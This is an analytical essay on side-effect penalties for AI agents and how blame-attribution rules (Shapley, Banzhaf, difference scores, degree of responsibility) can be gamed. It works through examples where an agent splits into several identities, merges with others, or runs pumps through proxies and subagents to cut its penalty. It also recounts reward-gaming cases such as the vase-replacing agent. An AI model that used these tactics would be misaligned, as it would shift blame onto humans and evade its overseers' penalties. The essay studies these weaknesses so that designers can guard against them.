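# How an AI agent could shift blame for side effects by exploiting the rules that divide it

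## What is divided when several parties cause one side effect?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a harmful change to an agent's surroundings that its task did not call for. The usual toy example is a robot that breaks a vase in its path while crossing a room, although it could have gone around. One remedy is a side-effect penalty, an amount that designers subtract from the agent's reward to account for the damage. If nothing else in the room can break a vase, the damage is clearly the agent's. But most places where people would want to use an AI agent also contain other people and other software, so a single harm can have several causes. An attribution rule determines how much of the harm to assign to each party, and that amount is the party's share.

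Economists and lawyers have long used such rules. An AI agent trained on its reward adds a complication, because it can lower its penalty either by doing less harm or by acting so that the rule assigns the same harm to someone else.

### The penalty and its default

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalised reward as

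r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state of the world, s, lies from a baseline state, s′, and the weight β sets how much that distance matters.

Even with one agent, the choice of baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started work, the agent is penalized for every change since, including changes that other people made. Krakovna and colleagues showed the consequence in a small grid world, where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry human while the agent has the unrelated task of reaching a goal square. If the human eats the sushi, the world departs from its starting state, so the agent does better by pushing the dish off the belt first. The incentive disappears if the baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing, because the human eats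 the sushi in that world too.

That replacement behaviour, called the default, is what we suppose a party did instead when we ask what would have happened without its actual conduct. Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that this comparison is meant to separate what the agent caused from what it did not. She also said that "doing nothing" is usually well defined in a toy environment, which has an explicit action for it, but much less so in the real world.

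A poorly chosen default can also cause problems. In another of the grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Agents trained with this penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. These worlds are tiny, but they show that reinforcement learning can produce agents that exploit differences between a penalty and the harm it is meant to measure.

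Later work applied such penalties in larger environments, but still to a single agent. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli penalised an agent for changing its ability to pursue an auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing for a step. On one set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, their agent caused 27.8% of the side effects caused by an agent trained without the penalty. They write that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent", so the penalty can fall only on the agent being trained.

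*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that are each harmless alone but block people's way when several carry large shelves through one narrow corridor at the same time. A central monitor computes a joint penalty for what the robots did together, a second component divides it into individual penalties, and each robot then replans separately.

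If the monitor gave every robot the full joint penalty, it would penalize robots for harm they could do nothing about, which is the sushi problem again. A robot also could not work out its best plan without knowing everyone else's. In a trial with two physical robots, dividing the penalty reduced the proportion of harmful states from 40.33% to 10.33%. A modified version of a simpler rule, the difference score described below, reduced it only to 38.86%. A trial with two robots on one map is weak evidence for ranking the rules, and it did not test whether one robot could shift its penalty onto the other.

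### What the agent's reward leaves out

In a shared environment, the agent's objective becomes

task reward − β × share.

The agent is penalized only for its assigned share of the harm, not for the total. Suppose two courses of action, A and B, earn the same task reward and cause the same harm, but the rule assigns the agent a share of s_A for A and a smaller share, s_B, for B. Whatever the size of the total harm, B then scores higher than A by β × (s_A − s_B), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β = 1 and shares of 30 and 20, B is worth 10 more units of reward, though nobody affected by the harm could tell the two apart.

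The agent would give up as much as 10 units of task reward to make that switch. It would also accept a larger harm if its own share fell, so it would prefer a share of 20 in a harm of 90 to a share of 30 in a harm of 60. It need not intend to deceive anyone, because the incentive comes from subtracting its share of the harm from its reward. The same incentive exists under any rule that lets the share change while the harm stays the same.

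Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the task above avoiding side effects instead of adding the two aims together, so a robot considers side effects only when choosing among plans that do the task well enough. This stops the robot from giving up much of its task performance to reduce its share of the blame. Among the plans that do well enough, it still picks the one that gives it the smallest share.

### A spill with two causes

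Suppose a human supervisor looks after a valve at a plant and an AI agent runs a pump. If the supervisor leaves the valve open and at least one AI-run pump is running, 60 units spill. The plant has one pump for now. Today the valve was open and the pump ran, so the spill occurred.

To divide the 60 units, one first sets a default for each party. Let the supervisor's be closing the valve and the pump's be staying off. The harm game is then a function that gives, for every group of parties, the harm that occurs if the members of the group act as they actually did and everybody else follows their default:

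| Who acts as they actually did | Harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Supervisor only | 0 |
| Pump only | 0 |
| Supervisor and pump | 60 |

This is a cooperative game in the mathematical sense. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) defines such a game as a function that assigns a number to each group of players, with 0 for the empty group. In the example, each of the two contributions is necessary for anything to spill.

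The division depends heavily on the choice of defaults. Suppose valves in this plant normally stand open, and we take an open valve as the supervisor's default. The pump alone then produces the 60 units and the supervisor adds nothing to any group, so any rule that blames parties for what they add puts the whole spill on the pump. If we instead take running as the pump's default, because pumps are there to run, and the closed valve as the supervisor's, the whole spill falls on the supervisor, even though everyone's conduct and the amount spilled are the same.

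Researchers do not agree on which default to compare an agent's behaviour with. Krakovna and colleagues use inaction. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares what agents did with the best policy they could have followed, given what the others were doing. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern writes that there is not necessarily a right causal model, and he counts it as a virtue of his definition of causation that it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. That is reasonable for a court but less suitable for a penalty that an agent is optimising, since anything the agent can do to change the model may also change its share.

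### Four rules

The Shapley value lets the parties join one at a time, records how much harm each adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders. The example has two orders. If the supervisor joins first, the supervisor adds 0 and the pump then adds 60. If the pump joins first, the amounts swap. Each party's average is (0 + 60)/2 = 30. With n parties and a harm game v, party i's share is

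φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S of the other parties. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The number of groups doubles with every extra party, and 20 parties already make over a million of them. That is why Rustagi and Saisubramanian rate the rule as unworkable for hundreds of robots.

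The raw Banzhaf value uses the same added harms but gives every group S the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). The pump adds 0 when it joins the empty group and 60 when it joins the supervisor, so its value is 30. The supervisor's value is also 30. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the two rules always agree when there are two parties.

A party's difference score is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred if that party had followed its default and the other parties' actions had stayed the same. Without the pump there is no spill, so the pump's score is 60 − 0 = 60. The supervisor's score is also 60, so the scores add up to 120 for a spill of 60. A single-agent penalty with an inaction baseline is similar, except that the rest of the world can react to the agent's absence. Whether the others' actions or their policies stay fixed matters once an agent can influence what others do.

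The fourth rule gives each party a grade rather than a quantity. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each winning voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has degree 1. The spill already depends on the valve and on the pump, so k = 0 and both parties have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern also assign degree 1 to each of two children whose rocks shatter a bottle that takes both rocks to break.

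| Rule | Supervisor | Pump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Difference score | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | a grade, not a sum |

The agreement in the top two rows comes from having only two parties. Triantafyllou and colleagues ran a test with four agents, none of whom took an action that at least m of them had to take for the group to do well. With m = 1, any agent could have prevented the loss alone, so each has a difference score equal to the whole loss, and the scores total four times the loss. With m = 2, no agent could have prevented it alone, so all four difference scores are zero. Each agent is then decisive only when exactly one of the other three acts, which is true of 3 of the 8 possible groups of other agents. Its raw Banzhaf value is therefore 3/8 of the loss, and the four values total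 one and a half times the loss. The Shapley values add up to the loss for every m.

The degree of responsibility has a different limitation. It doesn't distinguish a party that causes an outcome alone from one of many parties whose actions were all necessary. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern raise this case themselves, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

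### Shapley's axioms, and the list they start from

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only one rule for dividing a harm meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the whole harm (full distribution). Two parties who add the same amount of harm to every group must bear equal shares (symmetry). A party that adds no harm to any group must bear no share. If two harms occur, a party's share of the combined harm must be the sum of its shares of each (additivity).

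In the spill, full distribution and symmetry are enough to determine the shares. The shares must total 60 and the parties are interchangeable in the table of harms, so each party's share is 30. Additivity is needed if the running pump also wrecks equipment worth 20 units, with or without the valve. The pump's share then rises to 30 + 20 = 50, and the supervisor's stays at 30. Averaging over the two orders of the combined game gives the same figures.

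The general proof builds on this by writing any harm game as a sum of simple games, possibly with minus signs. In each simple game, the harm requires every member of one particular group, so the members split it equally and outsiders bear none of it. By additivity, a party's share in the original game is the sum of its shares in the simple games, with the same signs. Suppose two children throw rocks at a $100 bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. The harm game is "$100 if the first child throws", plus "$100 if the second child throws", minus "$100 if both throw". Each child's share is $100 − $50 = $50.

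Working rules break even these mild-sounding requirements. The formula that Rustagi and Saisubramanian use distributes the full penalty and, for the spill, gives the same 30 and 30. If we add a bystander who could have done nothing about the spill, the formula assigns 24 each to the supervisor and the pump and 12 to the bystander, ignoring a tiny constant. The bystander gets a share because the formula gives every party some positive weight before accounting for what that party could have changed.

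The Shapley value is also the only division that satisfies a different set of axioms. Peyton Young kept full distribution and symmetry but replaced the last two requirements with strong monotonicity: if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, rely on Young's theorem to divide a group's blame among its members.

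All these theorems start from a fixed list of parties. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on tracing database answers to the facts behind them, follows the usual order, defining first a finite set of players, then a function on groups of those players, and then the axioms. Friedenberg and Halpern's model likewise assigns every action to a named agent before dividing blame. Their symmetry axiom covers renaming, so swapping the labels "supervisor" and "pump" only swaps their shares. Renaming matches old names with new ones one to one, so the axiom does not cover one party appearing under two names or two parties appearing under one. None of these axioms compares a two-party game with a three-party game, so the uniqueness theorem does not protect a designer who cannot tell how many parties there are.

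Shapley had gains in mind, such as a surplus that several producers earn together. His formula works equally well for harms, and *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explicitly lets the function represent either a common gain or a cost. The uniqueness theorem still holds. But parties want a larger share of a gain and a smaller share of a harm, so a manipulation that helps a party when people divide profits can hurt it when they divide damage, and vice versa.

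### A share is not a verdict

The pump's 30 units measure its causal part in the spill, relative to a list of parties and their defaults, but do not show whether anyone did wrong. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between causal responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. Chockler and Halpern define each marksman's blame as the degree of responsibility he should have expected before firing, which is 1/10 for all ten.

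Blame also depends on how much it would have cost a party to act differently. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a bill fails in a committee of seven. Two members who voted against it hold the same beliefs about their colleagues, but changing her vote would have cost the first 2,000 units and the second only 500. The first member's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.073, and the second's is about 0.120. A harm game built only from the votes and the result would assign them equal shares.

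The law sometimes comes close to a causal share. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) divides losses that spread through a network, following the logic of strict liability, under which an injurer answers for the losses she causes. Its weights coincide with a Shapley value, and parties that only suffer losses get a weight of zero. But courts also depart from causal shares when they hold defendants jointly and severally liable. The victim of the spill could then collect all 60 units from either defendant, who would have to recover part of the money from the other. This protects the victim when one defendant cannot pay. That reason does not apply to a penalty in training, which compensates nobody and serves only to change what the agent does.

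Some philosophers reject dividing responsibility at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a good stew: the flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of it. On that view, full distribution is a mistake. The spill gives him some support, because the pump's share of 30 units comes from the symmetry axiom and not from anything in the pipework. A designer can accept this and still need a number to subtract from the agent's reward. The designer can also drop full distribution, as the difference score does, and assign 60 units to each party.

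## What changes when one agent appears as several, or several appear as one?

Suppose the plant installs a second pump and the same AI agent runs both. With the valve open, running either pump or both spills the same 60 units. How those units are divided depends on who is listed as a party. If the parties are the supervisor and the agent, the Shapley value assigns 30 to each. If they are the supervisor and the two pumps, it assigns 40 to the supervisor and 10 to each pump, so the agent's total share falls to 20 even though the valve, the pumps and the spill are the same.

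Each entry on such a list is an identity, and whoever decides what one or more identities do is their controller. Splitting means that one controller appears as several identities, and merging means that several parties appear as one. Assume for now that controllers pay for all their identities, so splitting helps only if the separate shares add up to less than the single share would have been. (An agent that doesn't feel the penalties on some of its identities has an easier way out.)

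### What pays when there is a gain to divide

Most research on splitting and merging is about people who want a larger share of something good. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) studies businesses that team up over the internet and divide the profit. One participant can sign up under several names, or several can sign up as one.

Yokoo and colleagues first changed the model to assign values to sets of skills instead of groups of agents, where a skill can also be a resource. Values for groups of agents don't show what happens when an agent splits, because they don't specify what half an agent is worth. In the new model, a group of agents is worth whatever its members' skills are worth together. An agent splits by distributing its skills among several names. It can't claim skills it lacks, and two names can't claim the same skill.

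In their first pair of examples, a project is worth 1 and requires three skills, a, b and c. Agent 1 has a, and agent 2 has b and c. Both agents are necessary, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Agent 2 then registers b and c under separate names. Each of the three names is now necessary and gets 1/3, so agent 2's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The second pair starts with three agents who have one skill each, and the project now requires skill a and either b or c. Agent 1, who has skill a, adds the full value unless it joins first, which happens in a third of the orders. It therefore gets 2/3, and agents 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. If agents 2 and 3 sign up as a single agent, both parties are necessary, so the merged agent gets 1/2, compared with the total of 1/3 that agents 2 and 3 got separately.

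Someone who wants a larger share should therefore split skills that are jointly necessary and merge skills that are interchangeable. A party that wants a smaller share of a harm should do the opposite. *Divide and Conquer* (Bachrach and Elkind, 2008) points out that every split that reduces an agent's share of a gain corresponds to a merger that would benefit several agents. When the parties are dividing a harm, the same split benefits the agent by reducing its share.

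### Pumps that can replace each other

The plant with two pumps corresponds to the second pair of examples in reverse order. Skill a corresponds to the open valve, and skills b and c correspond to the running pumps. The agent saves 10 units when it appears as two identities.

The general case is not much harder. Suppose the agent runs k pumps, any one of which is enough, and each has its own entry on the list. There are k + 1 identities, and the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which they could join. The spill occurs as soon as the supervisor and at least one pump have joined. The supervisor comes first in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, and the first pump to follow then adds the 60 units. In all the other orders, at least one pump is already there when the supervisor joins, so the supervisor adds the 60 units. The shares are therefore

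supervisor: 60k/(k + 1)

all pumps together: 60/(k + 1)

With nine pumps, the supervisor pays 54 units for leaving one valve open, and the agent pays 6.

The results of the other three rules also change with the number of pumps, in different ways. The first number in each cell of the table is the supervisor's. The second is the total for all the pumps, except in the last column, where it is each pump's grade.

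| Pumps | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Difference score | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 60 and 60 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 40 and 20 | 45 and 30 | 60 and 0 | 1 and 1/2 |
| 3 | 45 and 15 | 52.5 and 22.5 | 60 and 0 | 1 and 1/3 |
| 9 | 54 and 6 | 59.9 and 1.1 | 60 and 0 | 1 and 1/9 |
| k | 60k/(k + 1) and 60/(k + 1) | 60(1 − 2^−k) and 60k · 2^−k | 60 and 0, if k is at least 2 | 1 and 1/k |

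The raw Banzhaf value averages over groups of identities instead of orders. With k pumps, each pump can join 2^k possible groups of other identities, and it adds 60 units only when it joins the supervisor alone. The supervisor adds 60 units to every group except the empty one. Going from one pump to two leaves the agent's combined share at 30, because two shares of 15 replace one of 30. The supervisor's share still rises from 30 to 45, so the shares total 75 units for a spill of 60. The agent's combined share first falls at the third pump. If we split the second of two pumps in half, the halves together keep its 15 units, but the first pump's share drops from 15 to 7.5 because it now has two substitutes.

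Under the difference score, the agent can cut its penalty from 60 to zero by splitting once. If the first pump had been off, the second would have caused the spill anyway, so the first pump's score is zero, and the second's is zero for the same reason. The supervisor's penalty doesn't rise, so nobody takes on the 60 the agent avoided. Under the Shapley value, the shares have to add up to 60, so any reduction in the agent's penalty raises the supervisor's by the same amount.

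Each pump's degree of responsibility falls to 1/k, because the other k − 1 pumps have to be off before the outcome depends on that pump. Whether this helps the agent depends on how a designer turns degrees into penalties. If each pump's penalty is 60 units times its own degree, the agent's total is k × 60/k = 60 for any number of pumps, so splitting does not reduce it. If the agent's penalty is instead 60 units times the highest degree among its pumps, it falls to 60/k.

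All these reductions have the same cause. When the agent counts as one identity, the rule compares the actual world with one in which both pumps are off. When each pump counts as a separate identity, the rule also uses worlds in which only one pump is off, where the running pump makes the other look harmless.

If two unrelated firms ran the two pumps, a share of 40 for the supervisor would be easy to defend, because the supervisor could have prevented the spill alone and neither firm could. But an agent that runs both pumps could also have prevented the spill alone, by switching both off. The harm game over three names is the same in both situations, so the Shapley value assigns the same shares in both. I think those shares are sensible only when the pumps are run by unrelated firms.

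### When the spill needs every pump

If the spill instead requires the open valve and both pumps, the supervisor and the two pumps are interchangeable in the harm game, so each gets 20 units. The agent's share is 40 units if its pumps have separate entries and 30 if they share one. Merging the entries shifts 10 units from the agent to the supervisor.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a formula for this case. They study payments to people who supply training data for machine learning, where a supplier can divide one dataset among several accounts. Suppose n parties are all necessary and one of them splits into k identities, all of which are necessary too. Before the split, that party's share is 1/n. Afterwards there are n + k − 1 identities with equal shares, and the party holds k of them. Splitting therefore multiplies its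 total by

nk/(n + k − 1).

With a supervisor and an agent, n = 2. Splitting into two pumps multiplies the agent's share by 4/3, from 30 to 40 units, as above. Three pumps multiply it by 3/2, to 45 units. As k grows, the factor approaches n, so the splitter's share approaches the whole amount. A data supplier would welcome that, but an agent penalized for a harm would want to merge instead, which would divide its penalty by the same factor.

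The formula applies only to jointly necessary contributions. For two interchangeable pumps, it would predict a total of 40 instead of the actual total of 20. So to tell whether splitting will help, an agent has to know both the number of identities and how the pumps' effects combine.

For two pumps there is a simple test. Suppose nothing spills when the valve is closed. With the valve open, let a be the spill when only the first pump runs, b the spill when only the second runs, and c the spill when both run. As a single identity, the agent pays c/2. To find its total as two identities, write the harm as a sum of simple games, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem. The supervisor and the first pump split a equally, and the supervisor and the second pump split b equally. All three split the remainder, c − a − b, which can be negative. The pumps' total is then a/2 + b/2 + 2(c − a − b)/3, and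 splitting changes the agent's bill by

(c − a − b)/6.

If either pump alone is enough to spill all 60 units, this is (60 − 60 − 60)/6 = −10. If the spill requires both pumps, this is 60/6 = +10. If each pump spills 30 units, for a total of 60, this is zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one list to the other.

The same two pumps produce very different bills under the other rules:

| Rule | One identity | Two interchangeable pumps | Two jointly necessary pumps |
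|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, agent's total | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Raw Banzhaf value, agent's total | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Difference score, agent's total | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Degree of responsibility, each identity | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The difference score gives the agent the strongest incentive in both directions. The agent's total under the raw Banzhaf value stays the same here only because there are two pumps. With three jointly necessary pumps, each adds 60 units to just one of the eight groups of other identities, so the agent's total is 3 × 7.5 = 22.5 units, compared with 30 as a single identity. Burnat and Davidson showed that, in general, splitting into k such identities changes a party's total by (k/2^k − 1/2) times the amount divided. They note that the raw Banzhaf value therefore discourages this kind of splitting among data suppliers, who would lose money by it. When the amount divided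 is a penalty, the same property encourages splitting, so a designer who borrowed the rule from a data market because it resists false names would give the agent a reason to use them.

Agents with different controllers can also lower their combined share by merging, but they have to cooperate. Suppose a harm of 60 units requires a contribution from each of five separate agents, who bear 12 units each. If three of them appear as one, the harm is divided among three identities, so the three partners together bear 20 units instead of 36. The other two agents now bear 20 each. The partners still have to agree on how to divide their 20 units, a bargaining problem that Bachrach and Elkind left for later work. If one partner had to bear all 20, it would be worse off than it was alone.

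### Harms with a threshold

Many harms occur only when the total of everyone's contributions passes some level. Suppose three operators each store 2 tonnes of goods on a warehouse floor, which collapses under too much weight and causes 60 units of damage. Each operator's default is to store nothing. By symmetry, each pays 20. One operator then registers its goods as two separate loads of 1 tonne. The result depends on how much the floor can bear:

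| Floor collapses at | Splitter's total | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | 20 | 20 |
| 5 tonnes | 10 | 25 |
| 6 tonnes | 30 | 15 |

If the floor collapses at 6 tonnes, every load is needed, so splitting increases the splitter's share of the blame. At 5 tonnes, the collapse needs both of the other operators and either one of the small loads. The small loads are therefore interchangeable, and splitting halves the splitter's share. At 4 tonnes, splitting leaves the share unchanged. Each small load matters only together with the other, which would tend to increase the splitter's share, but the other two operators can bring down the floor without the splitter, and this offsets the increase.

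The numbers come from three small games in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011). A weighted voting game gives each player a weight, and a group wins if its combined weight reaches a quota. Researchers use these games to study parliaments and shareholder meetings, and measure a player's voting power by its Shapley value. The floor has the same structure, except that reaching the quota causes a collapse instead of a win.

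Aziz and colleagues proved limits on how much splitting into two can change a player's total. If there are n players before the split, the new total is between 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the old one, and some games reach each limit. With nine players, splitting can multiply the total by at most 1.8, but it can also divide it by 5. Splitting is therefore a poor gamble for a voter who wants power, since the total can never quite double and the possible loss grows with the number of players. The same limits apply to someone held responsible for a harm, who wants a smaller total. At worst their share of the blame not quite doubles, and at best most of it disappears.

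With more than two identities, the total can fall even further. Aziz and colleagues consider two players of weight N and a quota of N + 1. Each player starts with 1/2. If one of them splits into N players of weight 1, the unsplit player needs only one of the small players to reach the quota, while the small players can't reach it without the unsplit one. The splitter's total falls from 1/2 to 1/(N + 1), a reduction by a factor of (N + 1)/2. The plant with N pumps is the same game, with the supervisor as the unsplit player. A political party that split this way would lose most of its power, but the agent with nine pumps benefits because its bill falls from 30 units to 6.

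Aziz and colleagues, like Bachrach and Elkind, miscount an example related to this game. Both state that with weights of 5 and 5 and a quota of 6, a player who splits in two increases its total to 2/3. The splitter's total in fact falls to 1/3, because the unsplit player completes the winning group in four of the six possible orders.

Splitting can also shift blame onto parties who had none. Suppose the floor collapses at 10 tonnes, one large operator stores 10 tonnes, and nine small operators store 1 tonne each. The large operator's goods are enough to bring down the floor, but the small operators' combined goods are not, so the Shapley value assigns all 60 units to the large operator. If the large operator registers its goods as ten loads of 1 tonne, there are 19 identical loads, and each is assigned 60/19, or about 3.2 units. The large operator's share falls to 31.6 units, and the nine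 small operators' combined share rises to 28.4.

The large operator can't do much better than that by splitting into single tonnes. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, proved that if all the other players have a weight of 1, the large players' combined power is never more than twice their proportion of the total weight. Splitting completely gives them exactly their proportion, so it can at most halve their joint bill. They conjecture that the same limit holds for any combination of splits. They checked about 5.8 million small games and 1.2 billion ways of splitting, and the largest reduction they found was a factor of 1.96. But the limit applies to the large players as a group, and one of them can still shift nearly all of its share to another, as the agent with many pumps does to the supervisor.

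No such limit exists for the Banzhaf value, even after rescaling the shares to add up to the whole harm. In an example from Gafni and colleagues, one player holds 3,200 of 67,200 units of weight and the quota is half the total. The rescaled Banzhaf value assigns almost all of the harm to that player. If the player splits into single units, their combined share is 1/21.

A split that lowers an agent's share of blame under one rule can raise it under another. In a game from Aziz and colleagues, one player has weight 2, four players have weight 1, and the quota is 5. If the player with weight 2 splits in two, its share of a 60-unit harm falls from 24 to 20 under the Shapley value, but rises from about 17.6 to 20 under the rescaled Banzhaf value.

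### How hard is it to find a good split?

Bachrach and Elkind hoped the difficulty of the calculation might protect these rules. They proved that deciding whether a player in a weighted voting game can increase its Shapley value by splitting is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can answer the question efficiently for every game. Aziz and colleagues extended the result to the rescaled Banzhaf value. In the more general model with skills, Yokoo and colleagues found that the problem is NP-complete for the Shapley value.

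The proofs for voting games use the classic puzzle of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two lists with the same sum. One can turn any such list into a voting game in which a player with very little voting weight affects the outcome only if the division is possible. Splitting that player increases its value if the division is possible and leaves it at zero otherwise. A fast method for spotting profitable splits would therefore also solve the puzzle.

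For an agent blamed for a harm, the question is instead whether splitting would lower its value. This is just as hard to determine, although the theorem about splitting doesn't show it. Aziz and colleagues also built a game in which merging two light players increases their total only if the puzzle has a solution. Splitting the merged player back into those two lowers its total in exactly the same cases.

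Still, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an agent may never meet one. If the weights are small whole numbers and the number of identities is limited, a computer can try every split. If some weights are large, it can estimate the Shapley value by drawing random orders and counting how often a player is decisive. By Aziz and colleagues' formula, about 26,500 random orders are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of players.

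Aziz and colleagues tested how much protection remains in practice. They generated random games with 5 to 24 players, weights averaging 200, and a quota between zero and the total weight, and tried every way of splitting one player's weight into two whole numbers. At least one split increased the player's Shapley value in over 95.5% of the games, and at least one increased the rescaled Banzhaf value in over 92.5%. They concluded that beneficial splits are easy to find in practice despite the hardness results.

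A player seeking power wants splits that raise its value, but an agent being penalized for a harm benefits from splits that lower it. In most of the settings tested, more than 70% of splits lowered the player's Shapley value. An agent penalized for harms in games like these would therefore usually reduce its penalty by splitting at random, without any search. But the games varied a lot. In some of them, over 99% of splits increased the player's value, so a random split would almost certainly have increased the penalty. Real harms may also have thresholds and contributions very different from the random ones in these games.

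Bachrach and Elkind offered two further reasons why hardness might matter. Whoever computes the shares may have more computing power than the players, and a player might not dare to split without being sure of the result. Neither reason is very reassuring for a penalty on an AI agent. The agent may have plenty of computing power, and an agent trained by trial and error doesn't have to calculate anything in advance if it can tell from its penalties which arrangement lowered them. Splitting is also less risky for the agent than it was for a voter, since splitting in two can never quite double its penalty. And in a case as simple as the pumps, the agent doesn't need to search for a good split, because every additional interchangeable identity lowers its Shapley share.

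The cost of an identity is a more practical obstacle to splitting. Burnat and Davidson point out that their formulas assume splitting is free, and that any fixed cost per identity would limit how many identities are worth creating. In the plant, the second pump identity saves the agent 10 units, the third saves 5, the fourth 3 and the fifth 2. If every extra identity cost 4 units, the agent would stop at three, and a cost above 10 would deter it from splitting. Such a fee wouldn't deter merging, however. If the spill needs both pumps, the agent already saves 10 units by registering them as one, and it would save the fee as well.

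## What if the agent does not pay for its proxies?

A data supplier who divides one dataset among several accounts profits from the split only if they collect the money from every account. A party that splits into several identities to avoid blame has no money to collect, so it can leave part of the penalty with an identity whose losses it doesn't bear.

Suppose the agent runs one of its two pumps in its own name and the other through a proxy, an identity that acts for the agent but is assigned its own share of the blame. The designer subtracts only the agent's own share from its reward. If the spill needs both pumps, the Shapley value assigns 20 units each to the supervisor, the agent and the proxy. If the designer subtracted both the agent's and the proxy's shares, the agent would lose 40 units, more than the 30 it would lose with a single identity, but here it loses only 20. If either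 pump is enough, the Shapley value assigns 40 units to the supervisor and 10 each to the agent and the proxy, so the agent loses 10 units instead of 30.

Suppose, as before, that the two pumps spill a and b when running alone and c when running together, and let the second pump be the proxy's. The agent's own share is a/2 + (c − a − b)/3, whereas a single identity would pay c/2. The agent therefore saves

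(c − a + 2b)/6.

This is negative only if the second pump somehow reduces the spill, and zero only if it makes no difference. Unlike an agent that pays for all its identities, this one doesn't need to know how the pumps' effects combine.

The other rules give a more mixed picture. The table shows what the agent itself pays, or its grade in the last row:

| Rule | Both pumps in its own name | One pump through a proxy, both needed | One pump through a proxy, either enough |
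|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Difference score | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The difference score stays at 60 when the spill needs both pumps, because the agent could still have prevented the spill by switching off its own pump. But if the agent hands both pumps to proxies, it runs neither, and every rule in the table gives it a score of zero unless the designer counts starting the proxies as one of the agent's actions.

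### Whose bill goes up?

When it takes both pumps to cause the spill, the agent's and supervisor's penalties each fall by 10 units, and the proxy bears 20. No person is worse off, but a third of the penalty no longer influences anyone. When either pump alone can cause the spill, the agent's penalty falls by 20 units. The proxy and the supervisor take on 10 units each, even though the supervisor did nothing different.

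The difference grows with the number of pumps. Suppose there are nine pumps and the agent runs eight of them through proxies. If it takes all nine to cause the spill, the supervisor and the agent bear 6 units each and the proxies together bear 48. If any one pump is enough, the supervisor bears 54 units, the proxies together about 5.3 and the agent about 0.7.

A designer could detect the first problem by adding up the penalties that somebody feels, which come to 12 units for a spill of 60. With the same check, the designer would find little wrong in the second case, where the supervisor and the agent together bear nearly 55. Yet the shares are most misleading about a person in that case, and an employer who used them to decide whom to discipline would pick the supervisor.

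### Penalties tied to one agent's abilities

Proxies can also escape penalties that don't divide blame. One example is attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' penalty on changes in an agent's abilities. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that such a penalty can miss what a second agent does, even one that the first agent built.

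In his grid world, a robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button. It incurs a penalty if it gets into a better position to press a red button than if it had done nothing. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a heavily penalised robot takes a long way round. If a second robot takes the short route for it, the first robot avoids the penalty, because the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, and it hasn't moved.

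Armstrong argues that fixing this by counting the second robot's abilities too would first require the designer to define what counts as a subagent, his word for an agent that another agent creates. The first robot might set a boulder rolling instead, and it makes little sense to ask where the boulder could have gone if it had chosen differently.

To escape the penalty, the first robot has to give up some control. If the second robot obeys orders, the first can get the red button pressed by giving one, and the penalty returns. A penalty for losing abilities instead favors keeping the second robot obedient. If the first robot must give its legs to the second, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for that, unless the second robot would go there when told. Armstrong concluded that this kind of penalty still works when there are subagents, though it allows the agent to have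 an obedient one.

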